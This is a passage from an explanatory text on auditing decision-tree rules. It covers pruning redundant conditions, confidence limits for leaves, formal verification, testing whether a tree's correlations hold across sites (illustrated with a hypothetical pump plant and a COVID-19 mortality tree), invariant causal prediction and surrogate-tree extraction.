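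Hong and colleagues call a condition matched if it raises the share of cases with the label that the leaf predicts, and mismatched if it lowers that share. In the rule for cool pumps with a ticket, "ticket open" is matched and "not overheating" is mismatched. In the rule that predicts "sound" for hot pumps without a ticket, "overheating" is mismatched because it lowers the share of sound pumps from 90% to 69%.

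Information gain does not show which conditions are mismatched, or even whether a branch has become more certain. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a node of 70 records in class 1 and 30 in class 0, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Each split below separates out a branch that is 90% class 1. The entropies and gains follow from the record counts.

| Branch that is 90% class 1 | Other branch | Entropy of the other branch | Gain of the split |
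|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 61 and 29 | 0.907 bits | 0.018 bits |
| 36 and 4 | 34 and 26 | 0.987 bits | 0.101 bits |
| 54 and 6 | 16 and 24 | 0.971 bits | 0.212 bits |
| 63 and 7 | 7 and 23 | 0.784 bits | 0.318 bits |

All four splits have a positive gain, but the first three leave the other branch more uncertain than the node was. That branch becomes more certain only when its share of class 0 exceeds 70%, the share of class 1 in the node. In the first two rows, class 1 is still the majority in the other branch. A leaf there would predict class 1 even though the last condition on its path made class 1 less likely, as in the rule for cool pumps.

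### Deleting conditions by the shape of the tree

A condition is irrelevant if an auditor can delete it without changing what the rule concludes. Pruning does not remove such conditions from the rules that survive, because each remaining leaf keeps every condition above it. Hong and colleagues propose two methods for shortening these rules. In both, a mismatch is a reason to suspect that a condition is irrelevant, but not proof.

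Method 1 starts from the mismatched conditions. For a tree that reports the share of each label as well as the label, it handles each rule as follows:

1. Find the largest subtree around the leaf in which all leaves predict the same label, and protect the mismatched conditions inside it.
2. Delete all the other mismatched conditions together, if this changes the share of the predicted label among the matching training records by no more than a tolerance ε in either direction.
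3. If the change is larger, try the conditions one at a time from the leaf upwards, and keep each deletion that leaves the total change within ε.

In the pump tree, both leaves under an open ticket predict "faulty", so step 1 protects "not overheating" from deletion. Deleting that condition would make the rule look more reliable but hide that the prediction is less certain for cool pumps. For the same reason, the tolerance applies in both directions, so a deletion also fails if it raises the share too much.

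When a rule gives only a label, Method 1 deletes either all the mismatched conditions or none of them. One way to justify the deletion is to check that every case meeting the shortened rule in a finite table has the right label, but this doesn't cover combinations missing from the table.

Method 2 ignores the proportions and looks only at the tree's shape. If one side of a split is a leaf that predicts "faulty" and the other side leads to further splits, the rule for any "faulty" leaf further down that second side can drop the condition that leads there. A pump that fails the condition lands in the first leaf and gets the same label. Hong and colleagues prove that all such conditions can be dropped at once. The shortened rules still cover every case and reproduce every prediction of the tree, and no two of them disagree about a case. Method 1 with a tolerance guarantees only that each rule's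 share on the training records stays within ε. Method 2 does not change the pump rule, because "not overheating" leads directly to a leaf, not to another split.

Hong and colleagues tried the label-only versions on a table of 14 weather cases, where an unpruned CART tree had seven rules with 23 conditions in total. Method 1 removed seven conditions and Method 2 removed five, without changing the prediction for any of the 14 cases. The four features allow 36 combinations, so this test didn't check Method 1 on the other 22.

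The experiments on rules with shares used eight data sets, each split into training and test records 30 times. The table gives the average results for CART trees of depth six, alongside those of two older procedures. Quinlan's 1987 procedure deletes conditions using statistical tests, while the logical test by Izza and colleagues deletes a condition only if doing so cannot change the tree's label.

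| Procedure | Rules shortened | Conditions removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Test records under conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 71% | 27% | +0.6 | 2.3% |
| Method 2 | 30% | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Logical test | 40% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Quinlan's procedure | 98% | 64% | +1.0 | 55% |

The last column matters because shortened rules, unlike those of the original tree, can overlap. After Quinlan's deletions, more than half of the test records matched rules with different labels, so their classification depended on which rule took priority. The small gain in average accuracy does not reflect this. Method 1's figure is low because Hong and colleagues chose ε for each data set to keep mean conflict below 5% without lowering mean accuracy. An auditor who sets ε without such tuning may see more conflict. The zeros for Method 2 and the logical test follow from proofs and will hold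 for any tree.

### Testing whether a condition is logically redundant

A condition is logically redundant if the remaining conditions in the rule already fix the label, whatever values the other features take. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a test that needs only the tree and no data:

1. Take one feature on the path and drop its conditions from the rule.
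2. Walk through the tree from the root. Where a node tests a feature that the rule still restricts, follow only the branches that agree with the rule. At every other node, follow all branches.
3. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different label, put the feature back. If it does not, leave the feature out.
4. Repeat for the next feature on the path, with the earlier deletions still in force.

In the rule for cool pumps with a ticket, the overheating condition is redundant, because without it the walk reaches two leaves that both predict "faulty". The ticket condition has to stay, because without it the walk can also reach the leaf for cool pumps with no ticket, which predicts "sound". Each walk visits a node at most once. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundant conditions from a whole tree built by IAI, a program that aims for interpretable trees.

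A more striking case comes from a tic-tac-toe tree produced by the optimal search of Hu and colleagues. One rule predicts a win for x from five conditions, each about whether x holds a particular square. Two of them, that x holds the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to make the tree predict a win. They don't guarantee a win in the game, since o may hold the square in between. The tree classifies only 83% of the boards correctly, and the test removes unneeded conditions from a mistaken rule as readily as from a correct one.

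Redundant features are common. In experiments using 67 public data sets, Izza and colleagues found at least one on an average of 32.1% of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9% of those from another learner, ITI. All 24 example trees taken from textbooks and research papers also had redundant features, including one from the book that introduced CART. The amount of redundancy depends on the learner as well as the data. In the earlier study *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), both learners' trees classified a mushroom data set perfectly, but 80% of the IAI tree's paths had redundant features, compared with 50% for ITI. On a mortality data set, the figures were 8% for IAI and 61% for ITI, whose tree had 433 paths compared with IAI's 56.

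Optimal trees can have redundant paths too. In four published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. These percentages are rough because each tree had only five to nine leaves, but Izza and colleagues prove that redundancy is unavoidable for some functions. Suppose an alarm should sound if any one of five sensors trips. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, a trip leads straight to "alarm", so the tree tests another sensor only if the first has not tripped. If it tests the sensors in numerical order, the last alarm rule is "sensors 1 to 4 have not tripped and sensor 5 has", although sensor 5 alone is enough. Every exact tree for this function has such a rule, because each case must end in exactly one leaf. An engineer who took the rule literally might think that sensor 5 counts only when the others have not tripped.

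Training can at least favor short explanations. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) used a training objective that includes the average number of features needed to explain a classification. On 20 real data sets, their trees were about as accurate as CART's and allowed much simpler explanations.

The conditions that survive the test may be only one of several sufficient sets, because the result can depend on the order in which the auditor tries the features. In a tree for one large data set, Izza and colleagues found a path of ten conditions with 39 different minimal sets of features, each containing two to four features and sufficient for the same label. An auditor who reports only one of these sets should say that others exist.

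### Label, probability and cause

Whether a condition is irrelevant depends on what the rule is supposed to conclude. Deleting "not overheating" leaves the label unchanged but raises the share of faulty pumps in the conclusion from 69% to 90%. If the shift engineer stops only pumps with at least an 80% chance of a fault, the 26 cool pumps with a ticket keep running under the full rule but all stop under the shortened one.

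Preserving a rule's probability does not guarantee that its label is preserved. Method 1 can extend a rule into a region where the tree predicts a different label, as long as the rule's overall share barely changes, and this is how its conflicts arise. The tolerance also gives no statistical assurance, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. With 18 faults in 26 pumps, the standard error of the share is about nine percentage points, so the data cannot resolve a difference as small as a five-point tolerance.

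Neither kind of deletion has anything to do with causes. The rule about cool pumps shows how far apart the three questions can be.

| Condition | Does deleting it leave the label fixed? | Share faulty after deletion (69% before) | Role in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not overheating | Yes | 90% | Absence of a cause |
| Ticket open | No | 20% | Effect of the fault |

By both standards the ticket is the essential condition, and a reader could drop the only condition about a real cause. The logical test depends on what the tree would predict for other inputs, and the ticket is necessary in that sense because the learner put it at the root. A rule with a single condition, like the one about asthma, cannot be shortened and can still get the direction of an effect wrong. Shortening rules therefore cannot replace the experts' labels for the features. An auditor should apply those labels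 to the full rule before shortening it, because a deleted condition may be the only visible sign that a branch depends on a forbidden variable higher in the tree.

### How many cases support a leaf

A rule that made no mistakes in training can still have a substantial error rate. If a leaf holds n independent cases and none is an error, the highest true error rate compatible with that at 95% confidence is

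1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 cases this is 7.2%. At that rate, 40 cases in a row would still be error-free one time in 20. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 error-free cases, and below 0.1% takes 2,995, which few leaves have. In the pump tree, the best alarm leaf has 2 errors in 74 cases, or 2.7%, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 8.3% for the true rate. For the leaf with 18 faults in 26 pumps, a 95% interval for the share of faulty pumps runs from roughly 50% to 83%, so the data only just support its label.

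These limits assume that somebody chose the group of cases before looking at the labels. A learner instead uses the labels to search for groups that look pure. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere, a given group of 40 cases has only a 1.5% chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent groups shows none is about 77%. This figure is only an illustration because candidate groups in a tree overlap, but the real limit for a leaf that the learner selected is higher than 7.2%.

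The remedy is to count errors on records that were not used to grow or prune the tree. This estimate is less precise, because a leaf with 40 training cases will get only about 17 cases from a test set that holds 30% of the data. Seventeen cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 16%. As with the bootstrap, the auditor should count whole pumps rather than single records.

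Removing a condition from a rule never reduces its number of cases, so it can make a prediction seem better supported than it is. Without "not overheating", the pump rule's support grows from 26 to 100, but the 74 additional pumps are all hot. Only the original 26 cases are relevant to a prediction about a cool pump with a ticket.

### What formal verification can prove

Records cover only some of the inputs a component may receive. For the rest, an auditor can examine the tree itself. A tree that tests one feature per split divides the possible inputs into separate boxes, one for each leaf, and gives the same output everywhere in a box. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) uses this property. For a single tree, checking every box is enough to prove a requirement. This check also exposes rules that no input can satisfy, and Izza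 and colleagues found such rules in some published trees.

The unpruned pump tree has four boxes. Among pumps with a ticket, the risk is 97% for those that are overheating and 69% for those that aren't. Among pumps without a ticket, the figures are 31% and 3%. The risk is higher with overheating in both cases, so the tree meets the requirement that overheating never lower the risk for every possible input. It fails the requirement that the alarm not use the ticket, because closing a hot pump's ticket switches its label from "faulty" to "sound".

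Models that combine many trees are harder to check, because every combination of leaves from different trees may define its own box. VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, was practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 when the inputs had few dimensions. Another approach uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) turns each path into a formula stating that its conditions imply its output. The auditor then adds the permitted range of inputs and the negation of the requirement. If no input satisfies all of these, the requirement holds throughout the range. Otherwise the solver returns an input that violates it. A range that is too wide can yield irrelevant counterexamples that no real pump could produce,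 while one that is too narrow can hide counterexamples that matter.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, shows that formal verification can find things a test set does not. The models predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and were trained on four features of 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. They were checked against requirements including that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk, and that the model not predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest free face, such as a river bank, when shaking was below 0.35 g. Only four training sites met those distance and shaking conditions, so accuracy is almost no evidence of how a model behaves under them.

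A model that summed many trees without constraints was 82.5% accurate and violated all four of Kumar's requirements. Forcing the predicted risk to rise with shaking made the model meet that requirement, but it still violated requirements that combined several features, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. None of 33 variants both exceeded 80% accuracy and met all four requirements. Scores that divide a prediction among the features did not reliably identify the violations, since the feature responsible could rank last of the four features.

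Such a proof is exact, but it covers only the property somebody wrote down. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that the two properties they check, stability under small input changes and outputs within a set range, are generally not enough for safety. Kumar describes the four earthquake requirements as necessary conditions, with thresholds that engineers should recalibrate for other sites. The pruned pump tree shows how weak a proven property can be. It never tests overheating, the only recorded cause, so overheating can never lower its predicted risk, and a solver would confirm the second requirement. The solver would also prove that an open ticket never lowers the risk. It receives only the tree, so it cannot check whether either property reflects how pumps fail.

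## Testing the rules where the correlations change

To find out whether the correlations behind a tree's rules will last, an auditor has to run the tree on cases from conditions where those correlations may differ. The auditor can't learn this by counting the cases in every leaf or proving properties of the whole tree.

### Why a random held-out set cannot expose a proxy

Developers usually test a tree on records they set aside at random before training. The random split gives both parts about the same mix of hot pumps, open tickets and faults. If an auditor holds out 60 of the 200 pump records, the ticket rule will be right for about 54 of them. A test set of 60,000 records from the same plant would only give a more precise estimate of the same 90%. The technicians' habits are the same in both parts, so a rule that depends on those habits passes the test.

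### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest improvement is to split the records by date, training on the earlier ones and testing on the later ones. This can expose rules that depend on a season, a sensor that the plant has since replaced or an old policy on tickets. But the same technicians usually work with the same software in both periods, so the split doesn't test rules that depend on habits that stayed constant.

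Testing on data from another site changes more things at once, such as the staff, the software and the age of the pumps. But the auditor can't choose which correlations differ, and two plants of one company may both follow the maintenance manual that created the proxy.

A stronger test deliberately changes the conditions so that the suspect correlation no longer holds. At the pump plant, the component could score every pump before the first inspection of the shift, when no new fault has a ticket, and technicians could then inspect all the pumps to establish the true labels. Existing records in which the ticket and overheating disagree can't replace this test, because technicians had already looked at those pumps too. Researchers have similarly tested classifiers on newly collected network traffic.

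The strongest test of a causal claim is to intervene on the variable. If engineers cool 100 randomly chosen pumps out of the 200 before any damage occurs, they should find about 20 faulty pumps in the cooled group and 50 in the other. If clerks instead open tickets for 100 randomly chosen pumps, they should find about 50 faulty pumps in each group. In a hospital this test is often impossible or unethical, which is why Cooper and colleagues rejected sending pneumonia patients home at random.

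The strength of the test an auditor needs depends on how the rule will be used. A rule that tells people to change a variable needs evidence from an intervention on that variable. For a rule that only predicts, data from the places and times where it will be used may be enough. The auditor should also test predictive rules that use only causes on such data, because researchers dispute whether causal features predict better in new places.

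### A plant where technicians open fewer tickets

Suppose a second plant has 200 pumps that overheat and fail just as in the first plant, without the worn bearings of the earlier example. Its technicians are behind with their paperwork and have opened tickets for only 50 of the 100 faulty pumps and 10 of the 100 sound ones. In a third plant, the technicians have the same habits as in the first, but the plant runs cooler, so only 50 of its 200 pumps overheat.

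| | First plant | Second plant | Third plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pumps | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Faulty among pumps with a ticket | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 63 of 76 (83%) |
| Faulty among pumps without a ticket | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 140 (36%) | 7 of 124 (6%) |
| Faulty among hot pumps | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Faulty among cool pumps | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
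| Accuracy of the ticket rule | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the overheating rule | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the second plant, the ticket rule classifies 50 faulty and 90 sound pumps correctly, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, below that of the overheating rule. The leaf that raises no alarm now contains 50 faulty pumps instead of 10, while the rule's alarms are still right 83% of the time. If engineers at the second plant inspected only the flagged pumps, they would find the alarm slightly less reliable but would not discover the missed faults. A test at a new site therefore needs true labels for a sample of the cases that the component passes as sound.

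The accuracy of the ticket's alarm leaf falls to 83% at the third plant too, although nobody there has changed how they open tickets. Faults are rarer there, so mistaken tickets for sound pumps make up a larger share of all tickets. An auditor can tell a change in ticketing from a change in the fault rate by also checking what share of faulty pumps, and of sound ones, have a ticket. At the third plant these shares are 90% and 10%, as at the first, while at the second plant only 50% of faulty pumps have a ticket.

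### Comparing the sites leaf by leaf

Overall accuracy can hide a change in one leaf, particularly a small one, so the auditor should compare the sites for each leaf separately:

1. Freeze the tree and its thresholds before anyone looks at the labels from the new site.
2. Send every new record down the tree, and count the cases and the faults in each leaf.
3. Compare each leaf's fault rate with its rate on held-out records from the first site, because the rates on the training records are often too good.
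4. Divide the accepted risk of a false finding by the number of leaves, and use the result as the significance level for each leaf.
5. Report a confidence interval for each difference as well.

Step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, if the true rates in a 20-leaf tree are all unchanged, there is still a 64% chance that at least one leaf shows a "significant" change at the usual 5% level. For the two leaves of the ticket rule, the corrected level is 2.5%. Between the first and second plants, the fault rate in the leaf without a ticket rises by 26 percentage points, or about 4.5 standard errors, which is far more than chance would be likely to produce. The alarm leaf's rate falls by 7 points, which is only 1.2 standard errors and not significant.

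The second result does not show that the alarm leaf is stable, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 4, which is consistent with a serious deterioration. Even the fault rate among hot pumps, which is exactly 80% at both plants, has an interval of plus or minus 11 points. To claim stability, the auditor should set the largest acceptable change in advance and show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

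Smaller changes take many more cases to detect. The table gives the approximate number of cases required in a leaf at each site for an 80% chance of detecting a change.

| Change in the fault rate | Testing one leaf | Testing 20 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 36% | 38 | 73 |
| From 10% to 20% | 197 | 374 |
| From 10% to 15% | 683 | 1,300 |

Few leaves in a deep tree receive 1,300 cases at each of two sites, so the auditor may have to merge leaves to get enough. It is best to merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same label and use the same kinds of feature, and to do this before seeing the new labels.

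The unpruned pump tree shows how merging leaves can hide a problem. At the first plant, 31% of the hot pumps without a ticket are faulty, so the tree labels them sound. At the second plant, 40 of 58 such pumps (69%) are faulty, so this label is wrong for most of them. Merging this leaf with the one for cool pumps without a ticket gives the 36% in the earlier table, and the auditor would no longer see that the faults are concentrated among the hot pumps.

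### A three-variable tree for COVID-19 deaths

Researchers have tested a well-known medical decision tree several times at other sites. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a small tree that predicts whether a hospital patient will die. It uses three blood measurements: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells; C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation; and lymphocytes as a percentage of white blood cells. High LDH, high C-reactive protein and a low lymphocyte percentage are associated with death.

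The records came from 375 patients in Wuhan, of whom 174 died. Yan and colleagues used an ensemble of many trees to choose the three features, trained a single tree on them, and tested it on 110 other patients, 13 of whom died. They claimed more than 90% accuracy. *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2021), a test of the tree in India, gives the result as 100% for survival and 81% for mortality. The 81% fits 13 correct predictions of death out of 16. It cannot be the share of the 13 deaths that the tree predicted, since 10 of 13 is 77% and 11 of 13 is 85%. If that is what it means, the tree predicted every death, wrongly predicted death for three survivors, and was right for 107 of the 110 patients, or 97%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 88%.

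Published accounts disagree about when the hospital took the blood samples. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, say that Yan and colleagues used the final samples from each patient's stay. The Indian paper describes the inputs as values from the day of admission, which is when a hospital would most want a prediction. Someone who follows that description will apply the tree at an earlier stage of the illness than the one it was trained on.

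Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022), in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, report that on 120 patients from their Indian cohort, whose blood was tested on admission, the tree's accuracy was 88% for mortality but only 65.26% for what they call severity. They also use "severity" for the Wuhan figure that the earlier Indian paper calls survival, so the 65.26% probably refers to survival too. If the two percentages describe two groups that together make up the 120 patients, the tree must have been right for 62 of 95 patients in one group and 22 of 25 in the other, or 84 of 120 (70%) overall.

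Those counts can still be read in two ways. If the groups are patients who actually survived or died, the tree missed 3 deaths and wrongly predicted that 33 survivors would die. If the groups are patients who were predicted to survive or die, which is how the Wuhan percentages seem to work, the tree missed 33 of 55 deaths. A hospital might accept the first pattern of errors in a triage tool but would be unlikely to accept the second, so an auditor should insist on the full table of predictions and outcomes.

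The tests in Europe and the United States were also discouraging. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, cites validations in French, Dutch and American patients as evidence that the tree has limited performance on external data. Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, say that the tree failed to validate in the Dutch patients.

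Other studies gave better results for the same blood values, though not for the same tree. Bai and colleagues trained a random forest on admission samples from 1,352 patients at another hospital in Wuhan, using the same three values and two others. It reached an accuracy of over 91% and an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is more informative than the accuracy here because 90% of these patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would have been almost as accurate.

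Bai and colleagues then tested their approach on 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany. Using LDH, C-reactive protein, lymphocytes and neutrophils (another kind of white blood cell), it reached an accuracy of 97% and an AUC of 0.86. This is evidence that the markers are informative in a second country, but only nine of the German patients died, and the figures are for the best of several feature combinations that the researchers tried on those same patients.

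Masvekar and colleagues built a regression model for Italian patients from age, sex and the same three markers, with lymphocytes as a count instead of a percentage. In a group of 20 critically ill patients, the AUC was 0.88 for the first blood samples and 0.80 for later ones. In a larger group of critically ill patients, 62 of whom had all the values, the AUC was only 0.60 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75).

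### Why the tree did worse elsewhere

The studies suggest at least three explanations for the tree's failure besides its features not causing death.

One possible explanation is the small sample. Even if the tree caught all 13 deaths in the Wuhan test, its true detection rate could be as low as 79% at 95% confidence. Of its 16 predictions of death, 13 were correct, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 96% for the share that are correct. Ferreira suspects that the tree fitted chance patterns in its data. But accuracy was 97% in Wuhan and 70% in India, a gap of more than five standard errors. Chance in the two test sets cannot explain all of that gap, so something must have differed between the settings.

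One such difference is when the samples were taken. Ferreira reanalysed the Wuhan data separately for the first and last samples. The median LDH was 328 units per litre in the first samples and 261 in the last, and the median C-reactive protein fell from 51.9 to 23.9 milligrams per litre. None of the patients whose last LDH was below the median died, compared with 9% of those whose first LDH was below the median. Many survivors had recovered by the end of their stay, so the last samples separate the two outcomes more cleanly and can make a lower threshold look right. A patient who will recover may still be above that threshold on admission, and the tree would then raise a false alarm. One reading of the Indian figures suggests that this happened often.

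The markers are still useful in first samples, however. Bai and colleagues fitted separate models to the first and last samples and found comparable accuracy, though the tree they drew for the first samples was more complicated. The thresholds may therefore need changing even where the same features can be used.

The patients differed too. Ferreira's analysis divided them at age 62. In the older group 82% died, compared with 15% in the younger group. The median LDH in the younger group was 232.5, and 36% of the patients above it died. In the older group the median was 470, and 60% of the patients below it died. A younger patient with an LDH of 400 is therefore in a group where most survived, while an older patient with the same LDH is in a group where most died. The Wuhan tree does not use age, so the death rate in each of its leaves depends on how old a hospital's patients are.

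Meijs (2022) tested nine published COVID-19 models on 551 intensive-care patients in the border region of Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and found pooled AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70. Intensive-care patients are all very ill, so markers of severe illness distinguish between them less well, even if the relation between marker and death is the same as elsewhere. The weak result in the larger Italian group may have the same cause.

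LDH is one of the non-causal features. *Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk in patients* describes raised LDH as reflecting the destruction of cells and tissue. In a causal graph, damage to the lungs and other organs would have one arrow to LDH and another to death, which makes LDH a confounded marker. We would not expect lowering LDH without treating the damage to save anyone. But a marker with a close biological link to the damage can remain a good predictor in many hospitals, and the German result is some evidence that LDH does. Differences in timing and patients would also have made a tree built only from causes less accurate.

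An auditor should separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Refitting the tree on the first samples from the same Wuhan patients changes only the timing. Comparing Wuhan patients with patients of similar age and severity at another hospital, using samples from the same day of the stay, removes much of the difference in patients. If the death rates in the leaves still differ between the hospitals, the relation between the measurements and death has probably changed, perhaps because of better treatment or a different laboratory method.

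### Searching for relations that hold at every site

An auditor can also search data from several environments for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them, instead of testing a finished tree. An environment is any source of data with its own conditions, such as a plant, a hospital or a time period. The best-known method for this search is invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016. Gu, Fang and colleagues describe the principle and its limits in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025).

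1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether its relation to the label is the same in all environments.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Return the features that appear in every remaining subset.

The original method compares linear models, but for the pumps it is enough to compare fault rates. Between the first and second plants, overheating passes, because 80% of overheating pumps and 20% of the others are faulty at both. The ticket fails, both alone and paired with overheating. The empty subset also passes, because half the pumps are faulty at both plants. The method returns only features that appear in every passing subset, so it returns nothing. It has ruled out the ticket but has not identified overheating as a cause. Adding the third plant, where only 35% of pumps are faulty, eliminates the empty subset and leaves overheating as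 the only subset that passes.

The method is deliberately cautious, to guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every feature it returns is a direct cause of the label. It may not find all the causes, and Gu and colleagues note that it easily returns an empty set when the environments differ too little.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the auditor has to justify using the causal graph. The differences between environments may affect the features but not the process that produces the label. The table must include the label's direct causes, and no unrecorded variable may influence both a feature and the label. The label must not influence which environment a case belongs to, so a workshop that receives only pumps that have already failed elsewhere could not serve as an environment.

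Restricting a model to invariant features can reduce its accuracy. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. The method ignores the background because this match varies. That is the best choice in an environment where the match never holds, but it can lose useful information wherever the match holds more than half the time.

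The search also takes a lot of computation, because d features have 2^d subsets. The 74 blood tests in the Wuhan data give about 1.9 × 10²² subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a non-empty invariant subset exists is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This is true even with two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of all the correlations, and even when the environments differ enough to identify the right answer. By contrast, a computer can find the best linear predictor quickly.

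To avoid the worst case, they propose a regression that penalises each feature by how much including it could make predictions vary between environments. One setting moves the solution gradually from the most predictive model towards the causal one, and another limits the computing time. The method recovers the causal solution with little computation only under extra conditions on how the features are related.

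Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature combination from a moderate number of records, but no fast algorithm can find it if a related problem is as hard as they assume. Their result is weaker in one respect, because they do not derive this assumption from established results.

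These limits hardly affect an auditor who only wants to check an existing small tree. The three features of the COVID-19 tree have eight subsets, and ten features have 1,024, so a computer can test them all. The difficulty arises when the auditor searches for replacements among dozens or hundreds of columns.

The choice of environments matters even for a small tree. Zhou and colleagues show that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. If the spurious relations are the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one of their settings, the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

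As a rough check, they compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, take the gap between the highest and the lowest, and use the median gap over all features. Between the first two pump plants, the ticket's correlation with faults falls from 0.80 to 0.44, while overheating's stays at 0.60. A gap alone does not make a feature spurious, though. Overheating's correlation drops to 0.54 at the third plant only because fewer pumps overheat there.

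### What a pass leaves open

Comparing sites will not expose a proxy that works the same way at all of them. The unpruned pump tree, which uses both the ticket and overheating, passes the leaf-by-leaf test between the first and third plants perfectly, with fault rates of 97%, 69%, 31% and 3% in its four leaves at both. The plants differ in how often pumps overheat, but their technicians have the same habits, so the comparison doesn't test the ticket. The tree would still miss every new fault at the start of a shift at either plant.

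The pneumonia records, too, came from 78 hospitals. If nearly all of them sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, as Caruana and colleagues' explanation suggests, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death could have held in many of them. Before relying on a test across sites, an auditor should therefore ask the experts who drew the causal graph what produces each suspect correlation, then look for a site where that cause is known to differ.

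A rule can also fail the test when its feature is a cause. At the plant with the worn bearings, heat still damaged pumps, but more of the cool pumps broke, so the fault rates given overheating changed. If a manufacturer introduced seals that withstand heat, fewer hot pumps would break, and overheating would fail the invariance test between plants with old and new seals. An auditor who took that failure as proof that overheating was a proxy would delete the only recorded cause of the faults.

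## Auditing a tree that stands in for another model

In some components, a neural network or a random forest makes the decisions, and the rules that people read come from a surrogate tree trained to imitate that model's outputs. The same greedy algorithm often builds the surrogate, but its training labels are the model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Information gain in such a tree therefore measures how well a feature predicts the model's output.

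The auditor therefore has two separate questions to answer. The first is how well the tree matches the model, which fidelity measures as how often the two agree. The second is whether the model relies on the causes its designers intended. A suspicious split can appear because the tree misrepresents the model or because the model relies on unintended causes.

### Where a suspicious split comes from

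Suppose a network classifies the 200 pumps, and its surrogate tree splits once, on the repair ticket. If the network uses only the ticket, the tree agrees with it on every pump, and the split reveals a real defect in the network.

But the network might instead use each pump's full temperature curve and flag exactly the 100 hot pumps, while the analysts gave the tree only columns from the maintenance records. Of the 100 pumps with a ticket, 74 are hot, compared with 26 of the 100 without one. A tree that splits on the ticket therefore matches the network's output on 148 of the 200 pumps, or 74%. The tree uses the ticket only as a stand-in for temperature, and the network never uses the ticket at all.

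A surrogate tree can also hide the network's use of a proxy. Suppose the network flags every pump that has a ticket or is overheating. A tree that splits only on overheating agrees with the network on 174 pumps, or 87%, and differs only on the 26 cool pumps with a ticket. A tree that splits only on the ticket also agrees on 174 pumps, and the two splits have the same gain. The learner breaks the tie arbitrarily, so the auditor may see a tree that splits only on overheating, the legitimate cause.

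The auditor can tell these situations apart by changing the ticket in each record, leaving everything else the same, and counting how many of the network's outputs change.

| What the network uses | Only split in the surrogate | Fidelity | Outputs that change with the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Ticket | 100% | 200 of 200 |
| Temperature curve | Ticket | 74% | 0 of 200 |
| Ticket or overheating | Overheating | 87% | 100 of 200 |

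This test checks only how closely the tree matches the network. Deciding whether the network should use the ticket still requires the causal graph.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a program that extracts a surrogate tree from any model it can query. The numbers below are their suggested starting settings.

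1. Run the model on its training data and use its outputs as the labels.
2. Draw a random subsample, such as 30% of the data, and divide it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a CART tree on the training part.
4. Find the test cases on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's labels, so that later subsamples contain more of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
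6. Prune this tree to the 10 branches that cover the most cases.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 about 10 times, and choose the tree whose classifications agree most, on average, with those of the other trees.

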